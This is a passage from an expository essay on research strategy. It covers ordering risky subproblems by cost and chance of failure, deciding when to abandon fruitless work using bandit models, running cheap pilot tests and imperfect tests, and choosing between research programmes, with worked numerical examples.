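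Feige, Lovász and Tetali proved in 2004 that no fast algorithm can guarantee better than a factor of four for the simplest version of that problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Four is the worst case, and a team that updates its estimates and re-sorts after each result may do much better.

The problem stays easy under one form of dependence, where an experiment has failed and the researcher knows that exactly one component is at fault. The best order is to divide the cost of checking each component by the probability that it is at fault, and check the components from the lowest ratio to the highest. If all but one turn out to be sound, the last doesn't need checking.

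### Ruling out whole families of approaches

Steinhardt described research as a search through a branching tree of possibilities. Suppose a proof has three steps, with ten ways to try each. If the researcher can solve the steps separately, 30 attempts cover all the possibilities. If a choice at one step affects what will work at the others, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Steinhardt found that the steps usually did affect one another.

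He therefore recommended ruling out general approaches rather than individual attempts. One of his examples is a proof that uses the moment generating function, which summarises the distribution of a random quantity. There are many ways to bound this function, so a researcher should first ask whether any such bound could control the distribution well enough for the proof to work. If none could, every combination that uses one is ruled out at once.

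One failed attempt is weak evidence about a general approach, so Steinhardt habitually asked why an attempt had failed. He wanted to avoid other attempts that would fail in the same way or find a change that would remove the difficulty. For the same reason, he was less keen than most people on publishing negative results without an explanation of the failure.

He set a high standard for ruling anything out. Losing enthusiasm after a few failed attempts was not enough, because he found such feelings much less reliable than a solid argument that an approach would fail. He treated pessimism as a reason to look for that argument, and if he couldn't find one, he often became more optimistic. The high standard matters because a mistaken argument against the whole approach, unlike a mistake about one bound, affects more than one attempt and may remove hundreds of combinations, including some that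 would have worked.

Steinhardt argued that people who can dismiss bad ideas quickly can consider more ideas with only a small chance of working. He did not intend the method to favour safe ideas. He reported that he was now usually short of ideas to try rather than time to carry them out.

### Results that are useful on their own

The sensor team in the opening example gained nothing from a working circuit if the detector material failed. Often, though, a solved subproblem is a publishable theorem or a tool that other people can use. Let v be the value of such a result by itself, in the same units as the cost. The team receives v with chance p, so the net expected cost of the subproblem is c − pv, and its ratio becomes

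(c − pv)/(1 − p).

The proof by swapping neighbours still holds, because it works for any cost, including a negative one. The best order is also the same whether or not the team still receives v separately when the whole programme succeeds, because the chance of that success is the same in every order.

In the original example, A came last because its ratio was 60. If a solution to A is worth 6.5 months of work on its own, the ratio falls to (6 − 0.9 × 6.5)/0.1 = 1.5. This is below C's 5 and B's 6, so A moves from last to first. The expected work minus the expected value of a solution to A is 3.21 months for the order A, C, B, compared with 3.46 months for C, B, A.

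A still belongs last if it is worth less than six months, but first if it is worth more than about 6.1, so a small disagreement about the value of a likely result can reverse the order of the programme. Dividing by A's 10% chance of failure multiplies the effect of any change in its value by ten. B fails half the time, so the effect of the same change is only doubled. Some of the disagreement about where to start in AI alignment is likewise about how much a partial solution would be worth.

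If v exceeds c/p (about 6.7 months for A), the subproblem is worth attempting even without the rest of the programme. It should still come early, because if it fails, the team saves the time it would have spent on the other parts.

Agnetis and co-authors also studied a related problem in which jobs bring in revenue but may fail, and a failure blocks all later jobs on the same machine. With one machine and no costs, the formula above orders the jobs by decreasing pv/(1 − p). With two machines, finding the best assignment is NP-hard, but a simple method based on a similar ratio always earns at least 85% of the maximum expected revenue.

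### Working on several subproblems at once

Working on several subproblems at the same time saves calendar time but adds some unnecessary work. If people can stop as soon as they hear that another part has failed, they do less extra work than in the model Agnetis and colleagues used, where people finish everything they have started. The table below assumes that people can stop early and that one person works on each of the original subproblems, A, B and C.

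| Plan | Expected person-months of work | Expected months until the outcome is known | Months if the programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then B, then A | 5.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| B and C together, then A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 9 |
| All three together | 7.4 | 3.8 | 6 |

Starting everything at once takes 1.6 more person-months than the plan that requires the least work and gives an answer two months sooner on average. It is worthwhile if the team would spend more than 0.8 person-months to save a month of waiting. Running only B and C together is a much better trade, adding 0.2 person-months and saving 0.8 months. C takes one month, so if it fails, the team loses only one month of work on B.

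Alternative approaches involve the same trade-off. If two people try X and Y at the same time, they finish with B after 2.6 months on average instead of 3.8, but they do 4.6 person-months of work.

Another reason to combine tests is to share a fixed cost. Ünlüyurt describes models in which each round of testing has the same set-up cost no matter how many tests it includes, as when a team has to book a laboratory or hire a ship. If a project with such costs needs every subproblem to succeed, fast algorithms can get as close as desired to the minimum expected cost. For projects with a deadline, Agnetis and colleagues tried a simple method that starts with any feasible schedule and keeps swapping pairs of tests as long as a swap lowers the expected cost. It did very well in their computational experiments.

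## When the chance of success is itself unknown

When a researcher gives a subproblem a 50% chance of success, the figure is usually a guess, seldom based on a count of how often similar subproblems turned out to have solutions. On another day the same person might have said 30% or 70%. Whether that matters depends mainly on what the team can learn as it works.

### When only the average matters

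Uncertainty about a subproblem's chance of success makes no difference if each attempt gives one final answer and the team's beliefs about different subproblems are independent. In the earlier example, the order C, B, A takes 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.8 × p × 6 months on average, where p is B's chance of success. Suppose the team thinks p is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The expected time is 4.84 months in the first case and 6.76 months in the second. The average is 5.8 months, the same as if p were known to be 50%.

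This works because the formula for expected cost multiplies each chance by costs and by other chances, but never by itself. The expected cost is therefore a straight-line function of each chance, so averaging it over the possible values of p gives the same result as using their average. This holds for every order, so the best order doesn't change either.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose B and C rely on the same poorly understood technique, so their chances are equally likely to be 70% and 95% or 30% and 65%. The averages are still 50% and 80%, but the chance that both succeed rises from 40% to 43%. Once C has succeeded, B's chance is about 54%.

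If the team can try B more than once, it again needs to know more than the average chance of success. Suppose that average is 50% and the first attempt fails. If every attempt has a 50% chance regardless of earlier results, the second attempt also has a 50% chance. If the chance is either 30% or 70%, and both were equally likely at first, the failure makes 30% more likely, and the second attempt has a 42% chance. If B is either certain to work or impossible, the failure shows that it is impossible, so a second attempt is pointless.

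### Chances known only to lie in an interval

A cautious team may be unwilling to average over its guesses and may say only that each chance lies between two limits. Tan and Nagarajan (2026) studied this situation in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, for systems that pass if at least k of their n tests pass. The planner knows an interval for each test's chance of passing and must commit to a fixed list of tests. The aim is to find the list with the lowest worst-case expected cost, given that each chance could be anywhere in its interval.

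When all tests cost the same, Tan and Nagarajan found a fast method that sorts the tests by one end of their intervals and has a worst-case cost of at most twice the minimum. For unequal costs, their guarantee weakens as the intervals get closer to 0 or 1. If every interval lies between ε and 1 − ε, the method costs at most a constant times 1/√ε as much as the best list. Testing can end with either enough passes or too many failures. A higher chance of passing makes the first ending come sooner and the second come later, so even finding the worst case for a given list is hard.

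This difficulty does not arise in all-needed projects. Raising any of the chances can only increase the expected cost, c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …, because the team is then more likely to go on to later subproblems. The worst case for every order therefore occurs when each chance is at the upper limit of its interval, r. A cautious team can find the exact optimum by applying the ratio rule with r in place of p, sorting by c/(1 − r).

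Suppose B's chance of success lies between 30% and 70% and C's between 65% and 95%, while A's is still 90%. At the upper limits, the ratios are 3/0.3 = 10 for B and 1/0.05 = 20 for C, so B goes first. The worst-case expected time is 7.69 months for the order B, C, A and 7.84 months for C, B, A. With the midpoints, 50% and 80%, C would have gone first.

The cautious rule tends to postpone subproblems whose chances of success are poorly known. If two subproblems have the same cost and the same midpoint, the one with the wider interval has the higher upper limit, so the rule puts it later. The usual advice is the opposite, to test uncertain subproblems early. The rule differs because it uses an odd definition of the worst case: the project that costs the most, which is the one in which everything works and which few teams need protection from.

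A team that worries about waste could instead choose the order with the smallest maximum delay compared with the best order. In the example, starting with B could take up to 0.75 months longer than starting with C, while starting with C could take up to 0.55 months longer than starting with B. By that standard, C should go first after all.

### Losing confidence during fruitless work

In some work, such as the search for a proof, only success is conclusive. A simple model of such work assumes that success on a solvable subproblem arrives at random, at a constant rate of λ per year of work, and that success on an unsolvable one never arrives.

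Let p be the team's initial confidence that the subproblem is solvable. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after t years without success is

pe^(−λt) / (pe^(−λt) + 1 − p).

The numerator is the chance that the subproblem is solvable but the team has not solved it yet, and the denominator adds the chance that it is unsolvable. With p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the probability that the subproblem is solvable falls to 0.27 after one year without success and 0.12 after two.

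To find when the team should stop, suppose a solution is worth 10 and a year of work costs 1. When the team's confidence is b, a short further period of work succeeds at a rate of bλ per year, so it earns 10b a year on average. Continuing is worthwhile while 10b is above 1, so the team should stop when its confidence falls to 0.1. Starting from 0.5, this takes ln 9, or about 2.2, years without a success. Continuing past that point to learn more isn't worthwhile, because the only useful news would be a success, which the calculation already counts.

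A team that follows this rule has a 44% chance of solving the subproblem and about a 6% chance of abandoning it even though it is solvable. The team accepts the second risk to avoid working forever on an unsolvable subproblem. The expected work is 1.54 years, so the opportunity is worth 4.44 − 1.54 = 2.90 at the outset.

Economists call this kind of model an exponential bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits and the exponential distribution of the waiting time. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) considers a choice between a safe activity with a known income and a risky one that is either good or worthless. A good risky activity pays out repeatedly at random times. The first payment proves that it is good, and until then confidence falls as in the formula above.

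Repeated payments justify much more patience than a single prize, because a success reveals an income that will continue. Suppose the safe activity earns 1 a year, a good risky one earns 10 a year on average in payments that arrive once a year, and the researcher discounts future income at 10% a year. Under the formula that Keller and colleagues derived, the researcher stops when confidence that the risky activity is good falls to 0.01, which takes about 4.6 fruitless years from a starting confidence of 0.5. The formula can also be solved for the safe income that would make a researcher with a given confidence indifferent between the two activities. This income is called a reservation value and is useful for comparing whole programmes.

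Keller and colleagues mainly studied several groups that work on the same uncertain idea and see one another's results. Cooperating groups would give up at a lower level of confidence than a single group would, about 0.005 for two groups with the figures above. If each group acts in its own interest and all behave alike, they give up at the same confidence as a lone group. Each would rather let another group do the work and learn from its results, so the idea receives too little work.

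### When silence is good news

In the failure-rate model, by contrast, time without news raises the chance of success, because the event that arrives at random is the discovery that a task can't be done. A four-hour task that starts with a 40% chance of success has a 63% chance after two hours without a failure. This model roughly fits a person following a well-understood procedure, since each completed step removes a place where the work could have gone wrong.

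Many research tasks can show either that a subproblem is solvable or that it isn't. Suppose successes on a solvable subproblem arrive at rate λ, while an unsolvable one is found to be unsolvable at rate μ. As time passes without either result, confidence that the subproblem is solvable falls if λ is larger than μ, rises if μ is larger, and stays the same if they are equal. For example, with λ = 1 and μ = 0.5 per year, a year without a result lowers confidence from 0.5 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 if μ were 0.

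A researcher who has spent a year on a problem and found neither a solution nor a fatal obstacle should ask how likely the work was to reveal such an obstacle if one existed. If it almost certainly would have, there is reason for optimism. But if the work could only have revealed a success, as when someone tries proof after proof and never looks for a counterexample, a year without one is a reason to consider stopping.

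### Two parts that might both be impossible

When a project needs two such parts to succeed, the team must decide which to work on first and when to stop. Suppose the team is 90% confident that one part is solvable and 50% confident that the other is. Each part, if solvable, takes a year on average. Completing both is worth 10, and a year's work costs 1.

The calculation works backwards from the end. Once the team has solved one part, it faces the single-part problem described above. If a part has prior p and solving it is worth R, a team that gives up after T fruitless years succeeds with a chance of p(1 − e^(−T)) and works for p(1 − e^(−T)) + (1 − p)T years on average. The value of the attempt is therefore

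p(R − 1)(1 − e^(−T)) − (1 − p)T,

and the best T is the one at which confidence has fallen to 1/R. With R = 10, this gives 2.90 for the doubtful part on its own and 7.56 for the likely one. Those values then serve as the prize for solving the other part first.

| | Doubtful part first | Likely part first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for solving the first part | 7.56 | 2.90 |
| Confidence at which the team gives up on it | 0.13 | 0.34 |
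| Fruitless years before giving up on it | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Chance of completing the project | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Expected years of work | 1.93 | 2.44 |
| Expected value | 1.84 | 1.33 |

The doubtful part should come first. As with the ratio rule, the benefit is almost entirely saved work, because the order changes the chance of completing the project by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

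A team can't do better by switching between the parts as its confidence changes. If a plan has a week on one part immediately before a week on the other, with neither part yet solved, swapping the two weeks doesn't change which parts get solved or the total amount of work. The team still works both weeks, because it continues after a fruitless week and moves to the other part after a success. This assumes that the remaining part would still be worth working on, as it would be in any sensible plan. The order of the weeks therefore doesn't matter, and a plan is fully described by how long the team will work on each part before it gives up with neither solved.

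Dividing that time between the parts is always a mistake in this model. Fruitless work on a part lowers the team's confidence in it, and lowers the value of having only that part left by a larger proportion, because that value reaches zero while confidence is still 0.1. The team gains that value by solving the other part, so work on one part reduces the return on the other faster than it reduces its own return. If a plan divides the time and stops when another week on either part would be only just worthwhile, moving a little time from one part to the other improves the plan.

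After 1.9 years without success on the doubtful part, a project with only that part left would be worth about 0.05. Solving the likely part at that point would therefore gain the team about 0.05 and take about a year's work. The best plan is to stay with the doubtful part until it is solved or the project is abandoned, so no plan can achieve more than 1.84.

Speed can reverse the order, as it can under the ratio rule. If the likely part took about five weeks on average instead of a year, starting with it would be worth 2.46 and starting with the doubtful part would be worth 2.39.

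### When failure may mean only that the problem is hard

The calculations above assume that the team knows how quickly it would succeed at a solvable problem. If it doesn't, a year without success may mean that the approach is wrong, or that the approach is right but the problem takes longer to solve.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses this ambiguity for alternative approaches to one problem. The solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach, which has a known chance of being valid. A valid approach produces a solution at a higher rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver can't observe whether an approach is valid or whether the problem is easy.

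If the solver knows the problem's difficulty, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed time, then move on to a new one and never return. Wu proved that when the difficulty is unknown, it is best to go back to abandoned approaches. In one of his examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12, then divides effort equally between the two until 2.25 before thinking of a third. The solver gives each approach more time as the number of approaches grows.

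Returning to the first approach can make sense because failure on the second suggests that the problem is hard. On a hard problem, the earlier lack of success is weaker evidence that the first approach is invalid. With other values that Wu uses, the first approach has a 20.1% chance of being valid after one unit of fruitless work on it, and a 20.8% chance after another fruitless unit on the second. The increase is small, but the second failure also makes new approaches look less promising, and the two effects together can make returning the better choice.

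Wu's solver also keeps producing new approaches indefinitely if even hard problems have solutions. After long enough without success, the most likely explanation is that all the existing approaches are flawed. Work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's belief about difficulty gradually returns to its initial level. Some of this persistence comes from the model's assumptions that only new approaches have a direct cost and that continued work only causes delay. If hard problems are impossible, the solver produces only a limited number of approaches.

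### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

For some problems, we don't know enough even to narrow the possibilities to two rates. Nobody knew in advance whether Fermat's Last Theorem would take ten years of mathematicians' work or ten thousand. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a rough model for such problems, including building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture. He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty D and that people solve it when their total effort reaches D. The model is meant for cases where no tenfold range, from X to 10X, has more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

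When uncertainty is that wide, Cotton-Barratt suggested treating D as equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

so each doubling of effort adds the same chance. If a problem might take anything from one person-year to 10,000, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. Going from one person-year to two helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

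The chance that another year of work will succeed therefore falls steeply. After z units of effort without success, the next unit succeeds with a chance of about 1/(z ln(y/z)). In the example, that chance is 1.4% after ten person-years and 0.2% after 100.

Under this model, the stopping point depends much more on the prize than it does in the exponential bandit. In the single-part example of the exponential bandit, raising the prize from 10 to 100 moves the stopping point from 2.2 years to 4.6. Under this model, with difficulty spread from one person-year to 10,000, a solution worth 100 person-years justifies about 15 person-years of fruitless work, and one worth 1,000 justifies about 280. A few years of failure show only that the problem isn't one of the easiest, whereas in the exponential bandit they are strong evidence that it is unsolvable.

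The basic model assumes that the problem has a solution. In a discussion of the post, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the benefit by the chance that it does, and thought that people making a decision today hardly needed to update that chance. This is reasonable when deciding whether to start work, but less reasonable when deciding whether to stop. If the problem in the example initially has an even chance of being solvable, 100 person-years of work without success lower that chance to one in three.

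The model also fails when researchers know something about the structure of the problem. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a task includes a predictable component that takes 1,000 units of effort, so doubling the effort from 100 to 200 can't complete the task, however easy the rest is. Similarly, if a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, there is a large chance that success comes at that point and no chance that it comes later.

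He also warned against judging a large problem by its first few solved parts. Nearly all the difficulty may lie in one subproblem, so quick progress on the others may be a poor guide to how much work remains. A team that begins with its safest subproblems is especially likely to make this mistake.

### How well researchers can estimate the chances

Steinhardt's rough probability bands are a practical compromise, but each band needs numerical limits because people interpret verbal labels very differently. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) reports that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said he had expected people to take this as "not too good". *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting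 company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

Bands spaced by chance of failure, for example at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, suit the ratio rule better than bands of equal width, because the rule divides by the chance of failure. Correcting an estimated chance of success from 50% to 55% raises a subproblem's ratio by about a tenth, whereas correcting it from 90% to 95% doubles the ratio. With bands spaced this way, the effort of refining estimates goes mostly to the subproblems that seem safe.

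Researchers could in principle check their estimates against results. Steinhardt did this for durations. He divided his work into pieces of 20 minutes to two hours and kept a daily log of predicted and actual times. He thought a few weeks of this were enough to improve. Chances of success are much harder to check. If someone attempts 20 subproblems and correctly rates each at 70%, about 14 should succeed, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. A researcher who attempts a few subproblems a year would need most of a decade to collect even that much evidence.

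Abandoned work makes the log less informative. A researcher who stops after two fruitless years usually never learns whether the subproblem was solvable, so the log lacks this information for many of the cases in which the estimate mattered most. It can show how often the researcher succeeded, but not how often continuing would have led to success.

The stopping point doesn't have to be very accurate. In the single-part example, a team that started with a confidence of 0.3 when it should have been 0.5 would stop after about 1.35 years instead of 2.2 and lose 8% of the project's value. If it started with 0.7, it would stop after about three years and lose 5%. If solvable problems actually took two years on average instead of the assumed one, stopping at 2.2 years would lose only 3%. Starting with the wrong part loses more, reducing the expected value of the two-part project by 28%, from 1.84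 to 1.33.

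## Cheap partial tests before full attempts

There is often a quicker way to learn whether a subproblem can be solved than trying to solve it, which is the only way considered so far. For example, a team that wants to train a model on new data needn't prepare the whole data set first. Steinhardt suggested downloading a few thousand examples, reading some by hand and computing summary statistics, which can show that the data are unsuitable before anyone converts the rest of the files. The same examples may also be enough for a trial training run.

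A partial test needn't produce anything the finished project will use. Steinhardt's basic pattern was to test every component this way, as far as feasible, before completing any. He expected this to save considerably more than putting the tasks in the right order.

*Managing risks in research*, a 2021 post by an industrial researcher, describes a similar practice for projects that occupy several people for several years. The author lists every risk that comes to mind, about 50 for one project, and briefly looks at all the big ones before studying any of them closely. The author spends at most a week on each look, trying to estimate the risk better or reduce it, not to eliminate it.

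Some of the tests that take the least effort involve no building. *The value of testing riskiest assumptions* (2022), a British government blog post, describes a proposed product for businesses that was meant to be reusable across government. A broader investigation found no clear need for it, and its sponsors paused to reconsider. At the Department for Education, staff who had been discussing a portal for local jobs could ask whether the local bodies involved would realistically upload any vacancies. According to the post, the method is less useful for refining an existing service, because the team should already know that the service is valuable.

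### Tests of data and working systems

Often only one of a partial test's two possible results is conclusive, and which one it is depends on the kind of test.

Checking a sample of data can give fairly strong evidence for or against using it. Suppose a team needs text that contains a rare grammatical construction. If it finds none in 3,000 randomly chosen sentences, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one sentence in 1,000 contains the construction, which may be reason enough to reject the data. If it finds plenty, the collection has the right content, but converting the full collection could still fail, and a model might not learn from the data. Both conclusions require a random sample, because the first few thousand entries in a file may all come from one source.

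Steinhardt described a system with three components that interact in complicated ways, one of them hard to build. The team first makes a prototype with a "cheating" version of that component, which uses the test answers or other information that the real component won't have. The prototype's performance gives a ceiling, an upper limit on how well the system could perform. In a program that answers questions from a library of documents, for instance, a person could supply the right document each time in place of the search component. If the program then answers 70% of the questions correctly and the goal is 80%, better searching won't close the gap. If it answers 95%, the rest of the program is good enough, but the team still doesn't know whether it can build the search. When that is the main doubt, the team should build the search properly and cheat on everything else.

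A baseline is the performance of a simple or ready-made method, so it gives a lower limit on what is achievable. If a keyword search already lets the program answer 78% of the questions, the goal of 80% is probably within reach. With a ceiling of 95%, better searching can add at most 17 percentage points. A poor baseline shows only that the simple method isn't enough. Steinhardt valued baselines partly because complicated methods often do worse than simple ones.

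A brute-force solution is slow but easy to write, so a team can use one to test whether the results are useful before working on speed. To find duplicate records, for example, a program can compare every record with every other, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 records. If the matches are useless, a faster program that finds the same matches will be useless too. If they are good, only the speed remains in doubt, and the team can check the fast program for errors by comparing its output with the slow one's. The team learns little from brute force when speed was the main uncertainty, and the work slows down if each trial takes too long to run.

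### Tests of a claim before proving it

A researcher who wants to prove a claim about an algorithm can first run the algorithm to check whether the claim appears true. Suppose the claim is that an estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. The error should then halve each time the data quadruples. If it falls by only 30% each time, the claim is probably false, although the expected pattern might still appear with more data. Agreement in a thousand runs makes the claim more plausible but doesn't make it easier to prove. A single confirmed exception refutes a claim that is supposed to hold in every case.

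A simplified case tests the technique as well as the claim. Someone trying to prove a conjecture about all networks might first try the technique on networks without loops. If it can't work there, it can't prove the general claim. Success is weaker evidence, because the technique may depend on the absence of loops.

Counterexamples can also rule out a technique when the claim itself is true. Suppose a student wants to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd number n, and plans to show first that n − 1 is always divisible by 4. The number 3 is a counterexample to the intermediate step, since 3 − 1 = 2. The student needs another route, but the original claim still holds for 3, since 3² − 1 = 8.

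Steinhardt pointed out that if an argument would work equally well under a different assumption, a counterexample under that assumption also rules the argument out. Suppose a student wants to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd. An argument that never uses the fact that n is odd would apply to even numbers too. Since 2² − 1 = 3 isn't divisible by 8, every such argument must contain a mistake, and the student can discard them all without looking for it. Finding no counterexample leaves the question open. The researcher Paul Christiano uses a looser version of this test when he looks for failure stories, or accounts of possible disaster, in proposed alignment methods.

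### How much a partial test saves

The ratio rule applies to partial tests as well as full attempts. In the example with A, B and C, B takes three months and has an even chance of success. Suppose a 0.25-month pilot study always passes B if it is solvable and fails it 80% of the time if it is not. The pilot then has a 40% chance of ending the programme, so its ratio is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.6. This is far below C's ratio of 5, so the pilot goes first.

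The pilot passes 60% of the time, and after a pass B's chance of success is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The expected time for the order pilot, C, B, A is

0.25 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.69 months.

The chance of completing the programme is still 36%, because the pilot never rejects a solvable B. If the team ran the pilot only after solving C, the average would be 5.04 months.

The pilot saves time when B is unsolvable. Without it, the team spends an average of 3.4 months on C and B before discovering that B can't be solved. The pilot prevents that loss in 40% of all programmes, which saves an average of 1.36 months per programme before subtracting the time the pilot takes. It would therefore be worth running even if it took more than a month.

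Piloting every component first can take longer on average than piloting only some of them. Suppose the team could run equally good pilots, also lasting 0.25 months, for A and C. Adding the pilot for A lowers the average from 4.69 to 4.48 months. Adding one for C as well raises it slightly, to 4.51, because a full attempt at C takes only a month and usually succeeds.

### When a test rejects a solvable subproblem

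Now suppose that the pilot for B also rejects a solvable B 20% of the time. The expected time falls further, from 4.69 to 3.87 months, but the chance of completing the programme drops from 36% to 28.8%. The time saved comes entirely from abandoning programmes in which the team could have solved B, so it is not an improvement in efficiency.

Whether the pilot is still worthwhile depends on the value of completing the programme. Compared with no pilot, it saves 1.93 months but lowers the team's chance of success by 7.2 percentage points. The saving and the loss balance when completing the programme is worth 1.93/0.072, or about 27 months of work. Above that value, the pilot does more harm than good.

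One remedy is to repeat the pilot after a rejection and abandon the programme only if the second run also rejects B. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the team gives up on a solvable B only 4% of the time.

| Plan | Expected months | Chance of success | Months per completed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 5.8 | 36% | 16.1 |
| Pilot with no false rejections | 4.69 | 36% | 13.0 |
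| Pilot with 20% false rejections | 3.87 | 28.8% | 13.4 |
| Same pilot, repeated after a rejection | 4.92 | 34.6% | 14.2 |

Repeating the pilot is better than running it once if the goal is worth more than about 18 months, and better than having no pilot if the goal is worth less than about 61 months. The last column matters to a team that can replace any programme it drops with an equally good one. Such a team should run the flawed pilot once and accept the false rejections. But Steinhardt, who was usually short of ideas, had more to lose by dropping one that could have worked.

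A pilot is often one hurried implementation of an approach, so Steinhardt's warning about failed implementations applies. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being sound, but only one in ten reasonable implementations of a sound approach works. One failed attempt then lowers the chance that the approach is sound from 50% to 47%. A team that gives up then will abandon nine out of ten sound approaches. A second pilot is useful only if it could give a different answer, so it should change whatever seems most likely to have made the first one fail. Ceilings are less likely to rule out a sound approach by mistake, because a well-chosen one puts an upper limit on what any implementation of the missing component could achieve.

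False rejections do the most damage when a subproblem is probably solvable. Suppose the team ran a pilot on A, which has a 90% chance of success, with the same two error rates of 20% each. The pilot would reject A 26% of the time, and 69% of those rejections would be wrong, compared with only 20% of the rejections for B.

### Repeated and combined tests

Ünlüyurt describes three ways researchers have accounted for such errors in sequential testing. The planner can assign a penalty to wrong conclusions (as in the example above), limit how often they may occur, or fix a budget and maximise the chance of a correct conclusion.

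In *Sequential testing of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, Wei, Coolen and colleagues stop testing once it reaches a set level of confidence. They define a test's error as the chance that a given result is wrong, which is what a team needs to know when deciding how to respond. If that chance is the same for all passes and the same for all failures, though the two may differ, a fast algorithm finds the cheapest plan. Each component can be tested only once, so testing can end without a conclusion. For example, if 10% of passes are wrong and a project needs three parts, the chance that all three are sound after passing is only 0.9³, or 73%. A team that wanted 90% confidence would need better tests. With ten parts, the chance is 35%, so the project is more likely to fail than succeed even if every part passes.

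Wei and colleagues cite a 1998 study of whether factories should retest the items they have rejected or the ones they have accepted. The answer depends on how much it costs to scrap good items compared with how important the quality of shipped items is. A research team can likewise retest rejected ideas to guard against losing a good one, or accepted ideas to guard against working for months on a bad one.

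Test errors also change the order in which to look for a single fault, such as the one broken component in a failed experiment. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) replaces each test's cost with an effective cost and keeps the usual ranking by chance per unit of cost. Let c be the cost of the test, s the chance that it finds a fault that is there, f the chance of a false alarm and C the cost of investigating one. The effective cost is then (c + fC)/s. A one-day check that finds 80% of faults and gives false alarms 20% of the time, each taking two days to investigate, is ranked as if it took 1.75 days. The result requires independent test errors and assumes that a round of tests that finds nothing has the same total cost in any order.

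Several different tests of one subproblem may be better than one test repeated. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) gives the example of a manufacturer looking for defects in bolts. Ultrasonic testing reaches deepest below the surface, while dye and magnetic-particle inspections are generally cheaper. The best next test depends on the results so far. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, concluded that a company may do better with many cheap tests if each finds different problems, but should run a few accurate ones if each test refines the last. In a simple form of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of one test. If finding problems late causes 16 weeks of avoidable work and each test takes one week, the team should run four tests. If each test takes a quarter of a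 week, the team should run eight.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999) showed in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* that when tests are imperfect, no finite number of them removes all doubt about which of several designs is best. Designers therefore have to choose how much confidence is enough. They also learn less from each imperfect result about what to test next, so they have less reason to wait for it, and running tests in parallel becomes more attractive.

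Bhaskaran and Erat (2025), in *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements*, found that a company using noisy tests may do best to launch a prototype other than the highest-scoring one. They also found that precise measurement is most valuable when the company's initial uncertainty is moderate. If a team is already nearly sure of the answer, even a precise result will rarely change its plans.

When a team needs only one of several alternatives, it must decide which to test partially first. Economists study this as a version of Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes containing prizes of unknown value and may keep one prize. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let the searcher either open a box partially for a lower fee, possibly learning less, or open it fully straight away. According to *Recent Developments in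 Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a searcher who makes a good choice in advance of which boxes to open partially can still expect at least 63% of the highest possible profit, and a simple threshold rule comes close to the maximum when there are many boxes. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) considers a version where the searcher aims to minimise cost and a cheap peek reveals a box's exact value. In that version, a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to peek into can keep the cost to at most about 1.41 times the minimum. These guarantees suggest that a team can decide at the start which approaches to pilot and lose only a limited amount by doing so.

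Nearly all of this work is theoretical. Ünlüyurt found very few applications that used real data. Many papers give medicine as their motivation, but Ünlüyurt reported that there was still no good medical example that combined the algorithms with clinical knowledge.

### Tools as an early investment

In its first weeks, a team has to divide its time between running partial tests and building tools, such as a script that automates a chore or a change that makes experiments run faster. Building a tool reveals little about whether the project can succeed, but it speeds up later work. Steinhardt found it hard to model the best time to build one.

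In the A, B, C example, suppose a tool takes half a month to build and shortens A from 6 months to 4.5. The team reaches A only 40% of the time, so the expected saving is 0.6 months before subtracting the time to build the tool. If the team builds it at the start, it gains 0.1 months on average. If the team waits until it has solved B and C, it gains 0.4 months on average, because it doesn't build the tool for programmes that fail before A.

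A tool that shortens every task by a quarter should come much earlier, but still after a good pilot. With the pilot that never rejects a solvable B, the programme takes an average of 3.88 months if the team builds the tool after the pilot passes, and 4.02 months if it builds the tool first. Waiting is faster on average because the pilot has a 40% chance of ending the programme, and the tool would shorten the pilot by only a few days.

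The researcher who limits each look at a risk to one week builds tools in a similar order. During that week, they ignore the usual rules of software engineering and write whatever code gives the quickest answer. Afterwards, they rewrite any useful parts properly or describe them in a design document for later.

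## Choosing between whole research programmes

A researcher can test the parts of a programme in the best order and still be working on the wrong programme. Choosing between programmes is like choosing between approaches to a subproblem, except that programmes may differ in how valuable success would be, as well as in the resources they need and their chances of success.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved the original version of Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher looks into several options one at a time and keeps only the best result. One of his applications was an organisation that could develop several technologies for the same purpose but would use only one.

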